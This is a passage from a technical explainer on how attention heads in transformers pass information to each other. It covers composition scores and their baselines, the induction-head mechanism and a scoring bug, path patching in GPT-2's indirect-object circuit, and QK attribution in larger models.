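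The size of the excess over chance matters more than the number of layers above chance, because a layer can pass with a very small excess. A layer counts as above chance if its overlap exceeds the random average by two standard deviations, and for GPT-2 small the standard deviation of the layer average is only 0.0002, so an overlap of 0.084 would have passed. The actual overlap of 0.188, multiplied by 64, gives a kernel of 12.0. This puts the average pair of heads in the same layer about 60 standard deviations above the random-subspace baseline, even though no information can pass between the two heads.

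Since untrained weights match the baseline almost exactly, the excess must come from training. *Flag Varieties* suggests weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, as one cause. If the sum of two heads' query matrices is fixed, the penalty is smallest when the two matrices are identical. This is only a toy model, because nothing fixes the sum in a real network. A simpler explanation is that the residual stream varies much more in some directions than in others, and heads learn to read the directions that vary most.

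A higher overlap score than random subspaces would give shows that training has shaped the weights, but not that it has connected these two heads. *Flag Varieties* cautions that the random baseline accounts only for the dimension of the subspaces, not for the effects of training.

Query subspaces might be a particularly bad case, since heads in one layer may simply attend to similar things. Yamagiwa and colleagues checked the overlap between writing and reading more directly by comparing the distribution of kernels in GPT-2 small with the random one for all 16 ways of pairing two heads' weights. Pairings of an earlier head's output weights with a later head's query, key or value weights were far from random. Pairings in the reverse order, where the later head writes and the earlier one reads, were much closer to random. If the overlap came only from directions that all heads use heavily,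 we would expect it to be high in both orders. This is good evidence that some of the overlap above the random level reflects communication between heads.

Even the pairing closest to random, an earlier head's value weights with a later head's output weights, had a noticeably different spread from the theoretical distribution. Yamagiwa and colleagues therefore advise caution with significance tests based on their formula and recommend a baseline built from the observed weights. The reversed pairs seem a natural choice because they involve the same model and the same kinds of weights but have no route for communication.

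### Stricter baselines

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should test claims about neural networks against explicit alternatives, such as a fully randomized network, a network with one block reset, a randomly rotated representation or a partly trained checkpoint. It calls beating a randomized network a low bar. For overlap scores, the alternatives differ mainly in how much of the trained model's structure they keep.

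| Baseline | What it keeps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random subspaces | Dimensions only | Nearly every trained pair may exceed it |
| Random rotations | Dimensions and singular values | Ignores directions that trained heads share |
| Untrained weights | Architecture and initialization | Close to random subspaces in GPT-2 |
| Reversed pairs | Trained weights of the same kinds | Mixes heads at different depths |
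| Other heads in the same layers | Directions common to those layers | Few comparisons, and some may be real connections |
| Subspaces drawn from activations | Directions in which the residual stream varies | Requires running the model on chosen text |

Untrained weights are mostly useful for finding errors in code, since the formula already predicts their score. Partly trained checkpoints are more informative. If the overlap between two heads jumps when a behavior appears, the timing supports a link between the overlap and the behavior, which a single final score can't show.

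Comparing a pair with other pairs of heads from the same two layers is probably the best default, because it keeps the trained structure and needs no input text. GPT-2 small has 144 pairs for any two layers. The p-value is the fraction of these pairs, including the pair itself, that score at least as high, so it can't go below about 0.007. The comparison is also too strict when several heads do the same job. If three heads in a layer all feed the same later head, each makes the other two look less exceptional.

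Some heads score highly with almost every other head. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that head 4.7 in GPT-2 small has large overlaps with the keys of many later heads, so a high score between 4.7 and any one of them is weak evidence of a special link. Subtracting each head's average score before comparing pairs can correct for this.

The last baseline in the table uses random directions typical of the model's activations instead of uniformly random ones. Computing it involves recording residual-stream vectors on a body of text, calculating their covariance matrix C, and drawing random vectors with that covariance. These vectors tend to point in directions along which the residual stream varies more.

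The choice of baseline can change the result a lot. Suppose ten of the 768 directions hold half of the residual stream's variance and half of a head's squared norm, with the rest of each spread evenly over the other directions. The expected read fraction is 0.0013 for a uniformly random direction and about 0.024, or 18 times as high, for a direction drawn from the activations. Compared with uniformly random directions, the head would seem specially tuned to almost anything the model commonly represents.

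Neuroscientists have used this method for years, usually to test whether two subspaces overlap less than expected. *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex* (2016) drew 10,000 random subspaces from the covariance of recorded neurons to check whether the separation between activity before and during a movement was just a result of having many neurons. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (2026) did much the same with 1,000 ten-dimensional subspaces.

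In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) looked for attention heads whose QK matrix increases attention between tokens that share a concept, such as "animal" or "joy", and whose OV matrix writes the same concept back. As a baseline for each head's alignment with the concept, they used its alignment with 5,000 random directions that matched the covariance of the activations. In each model, every concept had at least one head that passed this test, with a median of six.

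Goldberg and colleagues then removed heads in order of alignment. In 80 of 83 combinations of concept and model, this narrowed the gap between the most strongly activated tokens and typical ones more than removing heads in random order did. So heads that pass a strict test on weights tend to matter when the model runs. Goldberg and colleagues did not run the same experiment on heads chosen with a looser baseline, so it is unclear how much of this result is due to the stricter one.

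A baseline drawn from activations makes the result depend on the choice of text again. It can also hide real connections, because the earlier head's output is part of the residual stream, and if that output is large, the random directions will often resemble it.

### Testing thousands of pairs

At the usual 5 percent threshold, testing GPT-2 small's 9,504 head pairs for one route, such as outputs to keys, would produce about 475 false positives even if no heads were connected. Testing all three routes would produce about 1,426. The dead salmon's apparent brain activity came from the same mistake of running many tests without correcting for their number.

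The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For all 28,512 tests this gives 0.05/28,512, or about 0.0000018, which corresponds to 4.6 standard deviations for a normal distribution. Even with this correction, the random-subspace baseline is too easy to exceed. A kernel of 5.83 would pass, and the average kernel between query subspaces in the same layer is 12.0.

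Stricter baselines usually rely on random draws, and the number of draws limits how small a p-value can be. The p-value for a pair is (1 + the number of draws that score at least as high) / (1 + the number of draws). With 5,000 draws, it can't be lower than 0.0002, so no pair could pass the Bonferroni threshold. Passing it would take about 570,000 draws.

Another way to test the best pair in a scan takes less computation. One repeats the entire scan for each random draw and records only the highest score. The observed maximum must exceed these random maxima, which accounts for the search. Goldberg and colleagues do this when they select the best-aligned head for a concept at a given depth, repeating the selection for each of the 5,000 random directions.

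They then apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction across concepts and depths. It limits the expected share of false positives among the reported results, which is often more useful for a scan than trying to avoid any false positives at all. The procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last rank k at which the p-value is at most 0.05 × k / (number of tests). Every result up to that rank counts as a discovery. In a scan of 9,504 pairs with 200 discoveries, the cutoff would be about 0.001. With only 5,000 draws per pair, at least 39 pairs would have to beat every draw before any could count as a discovery.

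Even after these corrections, the pairs are not independent evidence. Each head in the first layer of GPT-2 small is paired with 132 later heads. If its write subspace happens to lie along directions that most of them read, dozens of those pairs can pass together, so a list of forty significant connections may reflect one unusual head.

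## How does the induction head route information, and what did its weights show?

The induction head is the best-known case of one head influencing where another attends. If "A B" appeared earlier and the current token is A again, the induction head makes B more likely to come next. Elhage and colleagues worked out the mechanism largely from the weights of a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. A bug in their code affected the composition scores they published for that model, so their other evidence matters more than it first seemed to.

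The task requires two heads in different layers. A first-layer head can compare only the tokens' own embeddings and positions. B's embedding contains nothing about the token before it, so a first-layer head can't search for the token that followed A last time.

### The mechanism, step by step

Suppose a text contains "A B … A", with the first A at position m, B at position m+1 and the second A at position i. Head a is a previous-token head in the first layer, and head b is the induction head in the second layer.

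1. At position m+1, head a attends to position m and adds W_OV^a x_m to the residual stream. This marks B's position as "preceded by A".
2. At position i, head b forms its query from the current token, A.
3. At position m+1, head b forms its key from the mark that head a left there.
4. The score for position m+1 now contains the term x_iᵀ W_QK^b W_OV^a x_m. This term is large when the current token matches the token before the candidate position, so head b attends to B.
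5. Head b's OV matrix reads B's embedding and writes a vector that raises the logit for B.

Head a leaves such a mark at every position, and head b compares A with all of them at once. If none match, head b attends to the first token of the text and contributes almost nothing.

Routing in this circuit is K-composition, because head b finds B through a key that head a supplied. Head b's own OV matrix only copies, and it would copy any other token just as readily if head b attended to it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) point out in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that B's identity is almost irrelevant to the induction head's attention but essential to its output. OV weights are still part of the routing, because head a's OV matrix supplies the content of the key.

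Someone who looks only at head b can easily miss head a, because head b's attention pattern shows that it attends to B but not how it found B. Elhage and colleagues warn that gradient-based methods, which estimate importance from the effect of tiny changes, can also miss head a. When head b puts almost all its attention on one position, its softmax is saturated, so a tiny change to the key has almost no effect.

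### A worked example

This example uses a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, and a residual stream with six dimensions. The first three coordinates encode the current token, so A is (1, 0, 0), B is (0, 1, 0) and C is (0, 0, 1). The last three encode the preceding token in the same way and start at zero. The text is "A B C A".

Head a always attends to the previous token, and its OV matrix copies the first three coordinates into the last three. Position 2 then holds (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0), meaning "B, preceded by A". Head b's QK matrix compares the first three coordinates at the current position with the last three at each candidate position and multiplies the match by 5. Head b's OV matrix copies the first three coordinates.

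At position 4, the scores for the four positions are 0, 5, 0 and 0, again without the √d_head scaling. The softmax gives position 2 a weight of 0.98 and the others 0.007 each, so the head's output is almost entirely B. The table shows the effect of changing one part of the circuit at a time.

| Change | Attention on positions 1 to 4 | Output for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 |
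| Remove head a | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Head a's OV matrix swaps the marks for A and B | 0.01, 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 |
| Head b's OV matrix swaps B and C | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 |

In the last two rows, changing an OV matrix produces the same output, but only the change to head a moves head b's attention.

The composition score for keys in this circuit is 1/√3, or 0.58, and the scores for queries and values are 0. Swapping the marks for A and B makes head b attend to the wrong token, but the score for keys is still 0.58. The score is computed from norms, so it measures how much of head a's output reaches head b's keys, but not whether head b matches each mark to the right token. The swap does change the nonzero eigenvalues of W_QK^b W_OV^a, from 5, 5 and 5 to 5, 5 and −5.

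### The evidence from the 2021 model

Elhage and colleagues first compared composition scores with the average for random matrices. In the scores they published, only K-composition stood out, linking one first-layer head to several second-layer heads. That first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token, and to a lesser extent to the current token and the one two back.

They then tested the second-layer heads on sequences of random tokens repeated three times. Ordinary language statistics are useless there, but the heads still attended to the token that had followed the earlier copy of the current one. This is good evidence of how the heads behave, though it doesn't show which weights cause that behavior.

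The eigenvalue test checks the mechanism more directly. An eigenvector is an input that a matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Let W_E be the embedding matrix and W_U the unembedding matrix, which converts residual-stream vectors into logits. If head b copies tokens, W_U W_OV^b W_E should have mostly positive eigenvalues, because each positive one corresponds to a combination of tokens that raises its own logits. If head b matches the current token with the mark from head a, W_Eᵀ W_QK^b W_OV^a W_E should also have mostly positive eigenvalues. A random matrix would have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, and many complex ones. All the induction heads were strongly positive on both measures.

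Elhage and colleagues chose these heads for their large K-composition, but they argue that this does not make the finding circular, because a large norm gives no reason to expect positive eigenvalues. The example above supports them, since swapping two marks left the norm unchanged but made an eigenvalue negative. They also did not use the heads' OV matrices in the selection, and those matrices had positive eigenvalues too.

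Positive eigenvalues don't prove that a matrix copies every token, though. For example, the matrix with rows (4, 3) and (−2, −1) has eigenvalues 1 and 2. If each column lists one token's effects on the two logits, the second token lowers its own logit by 1. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge such exceptions and treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying on average.

Their last test was an ablation, which removes part of a model's computation and measures the damage. The aim was to find out how much V-composition mattered in total, since many pairs of heads could each contribute a little. Removing a head outright would not answer this, because it would also remove the head's effect on later attention patterns. They used a series of runs instead:

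1. Run the model normally and record every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with those patterns fixed. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the residual stream in its place. The saved outputs contain only what each head reads from the token embeddings.
3. Run it with the same fixed patterns, adding the outputs saved in run 2. Every head now contributes, but no contribution has passed through the values of two heads. Save the new outputs, which do include information from earlier heads.
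4. Run it once more, adding the outputs saved in run 3. In a two-layer model, this restores the full computation.

The difference in loss between runs 3 and 4 is the total benefit of V-composition. Elhage and colleagues found it was small, and most of the benefit from attention came from second-layer heads acting individually. The fixed patterns include every effect of Q- and K-composition, so the experiment can't measure how much those matter. It also uses average loss, so V-composition could still matter in rare contexts.

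### The bug in the composition scores

The composition scores came from a software library that Elhage and colleagues had written to speed up calculations with low-rank matrices. For K-composition, they wanted the Frobenius norm of

W_Q^bᵀ W_K^b W_O^a W_V^a,

which is a 768 × 768 matrix in a model with 12 heads of 64 dimensions each. Moving a factor from one end of such a product to the other can shrink it to 64 × 64. This is legitimate for the trace, since tr(AB) = tr(BA), and for the nonzero eigenvalues, which are also the same for AB and BA. The library did the same for the Frobenius norm, where it is not valid.

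Two small matrices show the problem. Let A have rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and B have rows (1, 0) and (0, 0).

| | AB | BA |
|---|---|---|
| First row | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Second row | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Trace | 0 | 0 |
| Eigenvalues | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Frobenius norm | 0 | 1 |

B writes only the first coordinate and A reads only the second, so no information passes from B to A when B comes first. In the opposite order, A writes the first coordinate and B reads it.

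A valid shortcut is to compute the squared norm of AB as tr(AᵀA BBᵀ), which follows from the cyclic property of the trace. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) uses this to score every connection in GPT-2 small, including those of individual MLP neurons, in 15 seconds.

The faulty library calculated the norm of either W_K^b W_O^a W_V^a W_Q^bᵀ or W_V^a W_Q^bᵀ W_K^b W_O^a instead of the intended norm. Both products contain the factor W_V^a W_Q^bᵀ, which compares the directions that head a's values read with those that head b's queries read. The true K-composition score does not require those directions to overlap.

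They do coincide in an induction circuit, because the previous-token head has to pick up a token's identity and the induction head's query has to read token identity in the same form to match it. The faulty score was therefore high for induction and low for other uses of K-composition. In the six-dimensional example, both formulas give 0.58. If head b's queries read three other dimensions, the true score would still be 0.58 but the faulty one would be 0.

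Elhage and colleagues later published a correction with a new diagram. K-composition with the previous-token head was as important as before, but more heads composed than the original diagram showed. The main addition was a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens, which two of the induction heads also rely on.

The claim that induction heads use K-composition with a previous-token head still holds, but the claims that this was the only significant composition in the model and that most second-layer heads work alone do not. The eigenvalue results remain valid because the shortcut is valid for eigenvalues, and the ablation result remains valid because the ablation did not use composition scores.

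### Other ways to find the same token

An induction head could match more than one token if a head in an earlier layer attended to several recent tokens. In "X A B … X A", the induction head could then match both X and A before B. The key at B's position would carry information about X, two tokens back, and the query at the second A would carry information about the X just before it, through Q-composition. Elhage and colleagues suggested this to explain why some two-layer models had a first-layer head that attended further back than the previous token.

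Olsson and colleagues attribute the matching to K-composition "and to a lesser extent Q-composition". They also found signs of a different mechanism in GPT-2, which adds a position embedding to each token's vector at the start. In this mechanism, an earlier head at the second A attends to the first A and copies its position, m. The induction head's query then shifts this position forward by one, so the head attends to position m+1, where B is. The earlier head's output enters through the query, so this version needs no previous-token head. The 2021 models couldn't use this mechanism because they keep position information out of the residual stream.

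Both mechanisms make the later head attend to B and copy it, so you can't tell from an induction-like attention pattern which one a model uses. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) ranked the earlier heads that feed GPT-2 small's induction heads and found strong connections that would fit either mechanism. Previous-token heads had a median rank of 4 and appeared in 98 percent of cases. Duplicate-token heads, which attend to earlier copies of the current token, had a median rank of 2 and appeared in every case. The ranking combines queries, keys and values, so it does not show that the duplicate-token heads act through queries. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) applies the distinction between Q- and K-composition to masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one.

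### Does the dependence on previous-token heads replicate?

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues trained their own two-layer attention-only model with about 3 million parameters and tracked its K-composition scores using the intended formula. Two first-layer heads became previous-token heads, and two second-layer heads became induction heads.

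These heads began to compose between steps 900 and 6,500 of training. Previous-token attention in the two first-layer heads rose mostly between steps 6,500 and 17,000, and induction attention after step 8,500. Hoogland and colleagues report that some first-layer heads already attended more to the previous token in the earlier period, so their claim that composition began before any measurable change in attention patterns is slightly too strong. Still, the connection in the weights clearly appeared well before the induction behavior.

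Wang's scan covered seven models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. The strongest composition scores between heads recovered the known induction circuits, though Wang had not chosen a behavior to look for. The same score had been less reliable for the inhibition and mover heads in GPT-2 small.

Olsson and colleagues tested the role of keys by changing the architecture. They let each head mix the key at every position with the key from the position before:

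k_j → s k_j + (1 − s) k_{j−1},

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns in training. This gives a head directly what the previous-token head would otherwise have to provide. They measured in-context learning as the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. Ordinary one-layer models never developed much of it, but one-layer models with mixed keys did. Two-layer models with mixed keys developed it earlier in training than ordinary ones.

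This experiment is probably the best evidence that shifted keys are what a one-layer model lacks, because it changes only the keys. It doesn't show that large models get their shifted keys from previous-token heads, or that they still depend on them at the end of training.

*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal, 2026) removes language from the task. Its inputs are random vectors, and the final vector is correlated with exactly one earlier vector, at an unknown position. The model has to output a transformed version of the vector right after that match. Every sequence uses new random vectors, so the model cannot memorize which vector follows which.

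Gonon and colleagues trained models based on the GPT-2 and Llama 3 architectures, with 2 to 32 layers. Whenever a model solved the task, previous-token and induction heads appeared at the same time as a sharp drop in the loss. In one two-layer model, neither kind of head was visible at step 120, but by step 200 the first layer contained previous-token heads and the second contained induction heads. Models with one layer never solved the task. This evidence comes from attention patterns and the number of layers, so it shows that the two kinds of head develop together, but not that the induction heads' keys use the previous-token heads' output.

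In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) tested the dependence in larger language models by removing the previous-token heads from three models with about 1 billion active parameters. Each model then had to complete 2,000 sequences of the form "A B … A", in which A, B and the filler were unrelated.

| Model | Previous-token heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy with random heads removed |
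|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 8 | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 9 | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 8 | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

Accuracy fell to zero or nearly zero in all three models, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The models were rarely right to begin with, and OLMo 1B's 1 percent is 20 correct answers. In OLMoE 1B-7B, removing random heads also eliminated most of the correct answers.

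The random controls are a problem too. Their results are identical to those Xu reports for a separate experiment that removed only three or four induction heads, so Xu probably used the same, smaller control for both. Results also vary a lot with the heads chosen. When Xu repeated a related control in Pythia 1B with eight new random selections, accuracy ranged from 0.65 to 28.3 percent.

In OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, some of the removed heads also counted as induction heads, so the ablation did not affect only earlier heads. OLMo 1B's strongest previous-token head is in layer 11, so it can't feed the two heads in layers 2 and 4 that account for nearly all of the model's induction. Pythia 1B gives the clearest result of the three. None of its removed heads counted as induction heads, and the ablation reduced its correct answers from 81 to none.

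Removing previous-token heads one at a time can make them look unimportant. In a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters, Xu found that removing any one of three previous-token heads lowered accuracy by at most 1 percentage point, from a baseline of 16.1 percent. Removing a single induction head lowered it by 5 to 10 points. Xu identified nine previous-token heads among the model's 30 most specialized heads, so the others could probably compensate for the loss of one.

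*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) found a related dependence on previous-token heads in Gemma-2 9B, a larger model from Google. The prompts contained 16 worked additions whose answers were all one too high, and the model normally added one to its next answer as well. Removing these heads almost completely restored ordinary addition.

Removing a whole head also removes its contributions to later queries, values and MLPs. These ablations therefore show that the behavior depends on previous-token heads. The evidence that it depends on them through keys still comes mainly from the weights and the mixed-key experiment.

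## Do other known circuits route information as the induction head does?

In an induction circuit, the earlier head's output enters the later head through its keys. In some of the other circuits researchers have since worked out, the decisive output enters through the queries, or through both queries and keys. Which of these it enters through depends largely on where in the text the model has the information it needs.

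### Naming the right person in GPT-2 small

The best-known of these circuits contains the inhibition and mover heads that Merullo and colleagues studied. It performs indirect object identification (IOI), completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3 percent of such sentences. The logit difference averages 3.56, and most of their experiments measure how an intervention changes it.

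They traced the computation backward from the output with path patching, a kind of activation patching that changes only one route between two heads. Testing whether head a acts through head b's queries takes three steps:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and save every head's output in both runs.
2. Run the original sentence again with all heads' outputs fixed, except that head a gets its output from the other sentence. Record the query that head b now forms.
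3. Run the original sentence once more with only that query replaced, and measure the logit difference.

Recording head b's keys or values instead tests the other two routes.

The circuit works as follows:

1. Previous-token heads copy information about the first "John" to the next token, "went".
2. At the second "John", induction heads find "went" through its key. This is K-composition, as in the classical circuit. Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" straight to the first. Both groups write the location of the first "John" at the second.
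3. At the final token, "to", inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and copy this location from it. This is V-composition.
4. Name-mover heads, also at "to", receive the inhibition heads' output in their queries, which steers their attention away from "John". This is Q-composition. They attend mostly to "Mary" and copy the name to the output.

When Wang and colleagues patched the circuit's last link, from the four inhibition heads to the name movers' queries, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They did not patch the name movers' keys, because they expected keys so early in the sentence to contain little of use. A stronger reason is that each vector in GPT-2 depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so the vectors at "Mary" and the first "John" are the same whether the sentence continues with "John gave" or "Mary gave". Only the query can therefore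 make a name mover's attention to them depend on which name is repeated.

A name mover head copies the name it attends to. Wang and colleagues passed names through these heads' OV matrices and found the same name among the five highest logits more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

They also separated two signals in what the inhibition heads write, the repeated name itself and its earlier location. To do this, they patched in the heads' outputs from edited sentences. Replacing every name with a random one, for example, preserves the location but makes the name uninformative. The resulting logit differences roughly followed the formula

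2.31 × (location signal) + 0.99 × (name signal).

Each signal is 1 if it is unchanged and −1 if it indicates the other person, and the name signal is 0 for random names. The formula gives location more than twice as much weight as the name. With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so the model's output favored "John" almost as strongly as it had favored "Mary".

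In the classical circuit, induction heads pass on the identity of the token they attend to. Here that token is "went", which doesn't help in choosing a name, and later heads use the repeated name's location instead. Altering the location signal in the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads lowered the logit difference at least 88 percent as much as patching the inhibition heads did. Changing the repeated name but not its location had less than 8 percent of that effect. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the induction heads encode a location or check the heads' weights for K-composition.

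Marking each link with a single letter simplifies the circuit a little, because path patching through the inhibition heads' keys also had an effect, though a smaller one than patching through their values. The circuit is also incomplete. Its 26 heads alone achieve 87 percent of the model's logit difference, but removing certain sets of heads affected the circuit and the full model very differently, so the model must have other routes.

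### Can one find the links automatically?

Path patching requires a suitable second sentence and a separate experiment for every route. *Every Component Is a Lookup* introduces a method that needs only one run. It holds the attention patterns and MLP activations at their values from that run and passes credit for the output backward through the model. At each attention head, it divides the credit in three stages:

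1. Among the positions the head attended to, according to what each contributed to the head's output.
2. Equally among queries, keys and values.
3. Among the earlier components, according to their share of the attention score (for queries and keys) or of the value vector.

Each ranking starts from a chosen head and orders the earlier heads that feed its queries, keys or values. The table shows their median ranks over 100 IOI sentences and the share of cases in which they appeared at all. It leaves out heads in the model's first layer.

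| Connection | Queries | Keys | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inhibition to name mover | 1 (100%) | 10 (48%) | None found |
| Induction to inhibition | 3 (66%) | 5 (93%) | 2 (96%) |
| Duplicate-token to inhibition | 13 (35%) | 4 (91%) | 1 (95%) |
| Previous-token to induction | 10 (36%) | 3 (98%) | 9 (88%) |
| Duplicate-token to induction | 1 (100%) | 8 (10%) | 11 (32%) |

Every link from the patching experiments ranks in the top three on the expected side. This confirms less than it seems to, because the method gives each side a third of the credit by design. It can show which heads matter most for the queries, but not whether the queries matter more than the keys.

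Position also explains part of the contrast in the first row. The inhibition heads' output at "to" can enter the name movers' queries there, but not the keys at "Mary" or the first "John". The inhibition heads' own keys and values are a harder test because both come from the second "John", and their rankings are quite similar.

The last row conflicts with the patching results. It would fit the mechanism that Olsson and colleagues described in GPT-2, in which an earlier head supplies a position to the induction head's query. But Wang and colleagues looked for effects through these queries and found no significant ones. One possible explanation is that the method counts a rise in an attention score as a contribution even when the scores of all positions rise equally, which leaves the attention pattern unchanged. *Every Component Is a Lookup* itself cautions that a large contribution need not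 have a causal effect.

First-layer heads, for example, rank near the top for almost every later head, even in sentences without a repeated name. Comparing sentences with and without a repeated name helps separate these heads from the ones that do the task. Without a repeated name, duplicate-token head 3.0's share of the credit from the inhibition heads fell by 95 percent and induction head 5.5's by 92 percent, while the leading first-layer heads still appeared every time.

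The method also recovered most of a GPT-2 small circuit that Hanna, Liu and Variengien described in 2023. The circuit completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Seven attention heads read their values from early MLPs at the token "32", and the circuit passes the information on to later MLPs. With first-layer components excluded, one of those early MLPs typically ranked second among the sources of the heads' values. Since MLPs are at both ends of this route, a scan of head pairs would miss it.

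### Small models trained only on this task

The GPT-2 circuit may be more elaborate than the task requires. Adhikari trained tiny attention-only models, with a residual stream of eight dimensions, on a symbolic version of the task that uses six names. Each sequence has a start marker, two names, one of those names again and a second marker. The model must then predict the other name.

A model with one layer and one head gave each name a probability of about a half. Adding a second head to the layer gave the model perfect accuracy, even though heads in the same layer can't compose. One head contributes roughly the sum of the two names and the other roughly their difference. If "Mary" is correct, the total is (Mary + John) + (Mary − John), so "John" cancels.

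Adhikari describes the second head as attending to the repeated name and to whichever earlier name does not repeat. This can't be true of individual sequences. In a one-layer model, the query at the second marker is always the same, and the keys of the first two names don't depend on the third. For any given pair of names, the ratio between the head's attention to the first and its attention to the second is therefore fixed, whichever of them repeats. The reported pattern probably comes from averaging over names, and the contrast probably comes from what the head writes when it attends to the repeated name.

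A model with two layers and one head per layer also solved the task, but it used composition. Adhikari subtracted the first layer's output from the input to the second head's queries, keys or values, one at a time. Accuracy fell by about 100 percent for queries, 93 percent for values and 27 percent for keys. The abstract of Adhikari's 2026 version attributes the composition primarily to "query-key interactions", but these results suggest that it depends mainly on queries and values.

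The large effect through queries is expected because, as in GPT-2, the keys of the first two names can't reflect which one repeats. However, the percentages don't measure relative importance. A model that only lacked information about which name repeats could still pick one of the two at random and be right half the time. An accuracy near zero suggests that the subtraction pushed the model toward wrong answers or gave the second head inputs unlike any it received in training.

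### Induction when the current token is hidden

In ordinary induction, the current token's embedding forms the query. Masked diffusion models can't do this, because every position they fill in starts with the same mask embedding. If "X A Y" appears in one place and the model has to fill the gap in "X _ Y" somewhere else, the embedding at the gap contains nothing that would identify A.

*Induction in Both Directions* shows how small attention-only models solve this. A first-layer head, a, copies X from the left neighbor to the gap and does the same at A. A later head, b, compares the two copies. If the gap is at position i and A is at position j, the attention score contains the term

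x_{i−1}ᵀ (W_OV^a)ᵀ W_QK^b W_OV^a x_{j−1}.

Head a's OV matrix appears on both sides of W_QK^b, so the circuit uses both Q- and K-composition. Another first-layer head copies the right neighbor, Y, and a different set of later heads matches it in the same way. The answer can come before or after the gap because these models attend in both directions.

The study split the attention scores in six models into terms, each pairing one source of the query with one source of the key. For every induction head examined, the term in which the same first-layer pathway supplied both the query and the key contributed 2.7 to 8.3 attention logits, while all other terms contributed less than 2.4. Adding 2.7 to one position's score multiplies its attention relative to any other position by about 15, and adding 8.3 multiplies it by about 4,000.

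The first-layer heads also causally affect the models' predictions. Repetition raised the log-probability of the correct token by 3.5 to 4.7 nats across the six models, and removing the main previous-token head reduced this gain by 2.1 to 3.3 nats. In another test, the left and right neighbors matched passages that supported different answers. The models gave the two answers nearly equal probability, and removing the previous-token head shifted the prediction toward the answer supported by the right neighbor.

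The usual composition scores would not fully identify this circuit, because they measure head a's connection to head b's queries and to head b's keys separately. Both scores could be high even if head b never compared head a's output at one position with head a's output at another. Testing for this comparison requires the product with all three matrices.

Head b's OV matrix copies the attended token, as in ordinary induction, but not very precisely. In one representative head, only about one in five tokens in the vocabulary became the top prediction when the head attended to them.

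### Matching sounds and meanings

In larger models, some induction heads match more than exact tokens. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes several in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. It uses QK attribution to identify what a head matches. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains this method in detail.

QK attribution starts by writing each residual-stream vector approximately as a sum of features. These are directions, learned by a separate network, that often have a recognizable meaning, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". Suppose the vector at the query position is Σ_m a_m f_m and the vector at the key position is Σ_n b_n g_n, where f and g are feature directions and a and b are their strengths. Apart from scaling, a bias and an error term, the attention score is then

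Σ_m Σ_n a_m b_n (f_mᵀ W_QK g_n).

Each term is the amount one pair of features contributes to the score. If the two strengths are 3 and 2 and the factor in parentheses is 0.5, the pair adds 3. OV attribution applies the same idea to what the head reads from the attended position and what it writes.

One of the heads responds to rhyme. In a poem, it attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The main query feature represents an "-ea" sound at the end of a line, and the main key feature represents a line break after an "ee" sound. As in literal induction, the OV circuit promotes the token it reads, which here is a line break. Luger and colleagues conclude that "The fuzziness lives entirely in QK". They give a detailed attribution for only one pair of tokens, so this is a good illustration but fairly weak evidence about the head as a whole.

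The rhyming head must also depend on earlier components to move information about the preceding sound to the line break, because the line break's embedding doesn't contain it. A previous-token head plays this role in ordinary induction. QK attribution identifies the features that interact, but not which heads wrote them. It also explains individual attention scores, but not how positions compete in the softmax.

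Kamath and colleagues tested the role of keys. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". They suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only in the keys of a selected 3 to 10 percent of heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. The values at "Sally" were intact, so this is strong evidence that induction in a large model depends on information in the keys. They probably had to intervene on so many heads because others compensated. When they fixed the attention patterns of all other heads, fewer than half as many were enough.

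QK matrices can also favor a mismatch. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one city was foreign. In 98 percent of them, one head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other. In another text, the same head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an apparently irrelevant "a". An earlier head had written features related to Zambia at that "a", so the cause was K-composition. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08.

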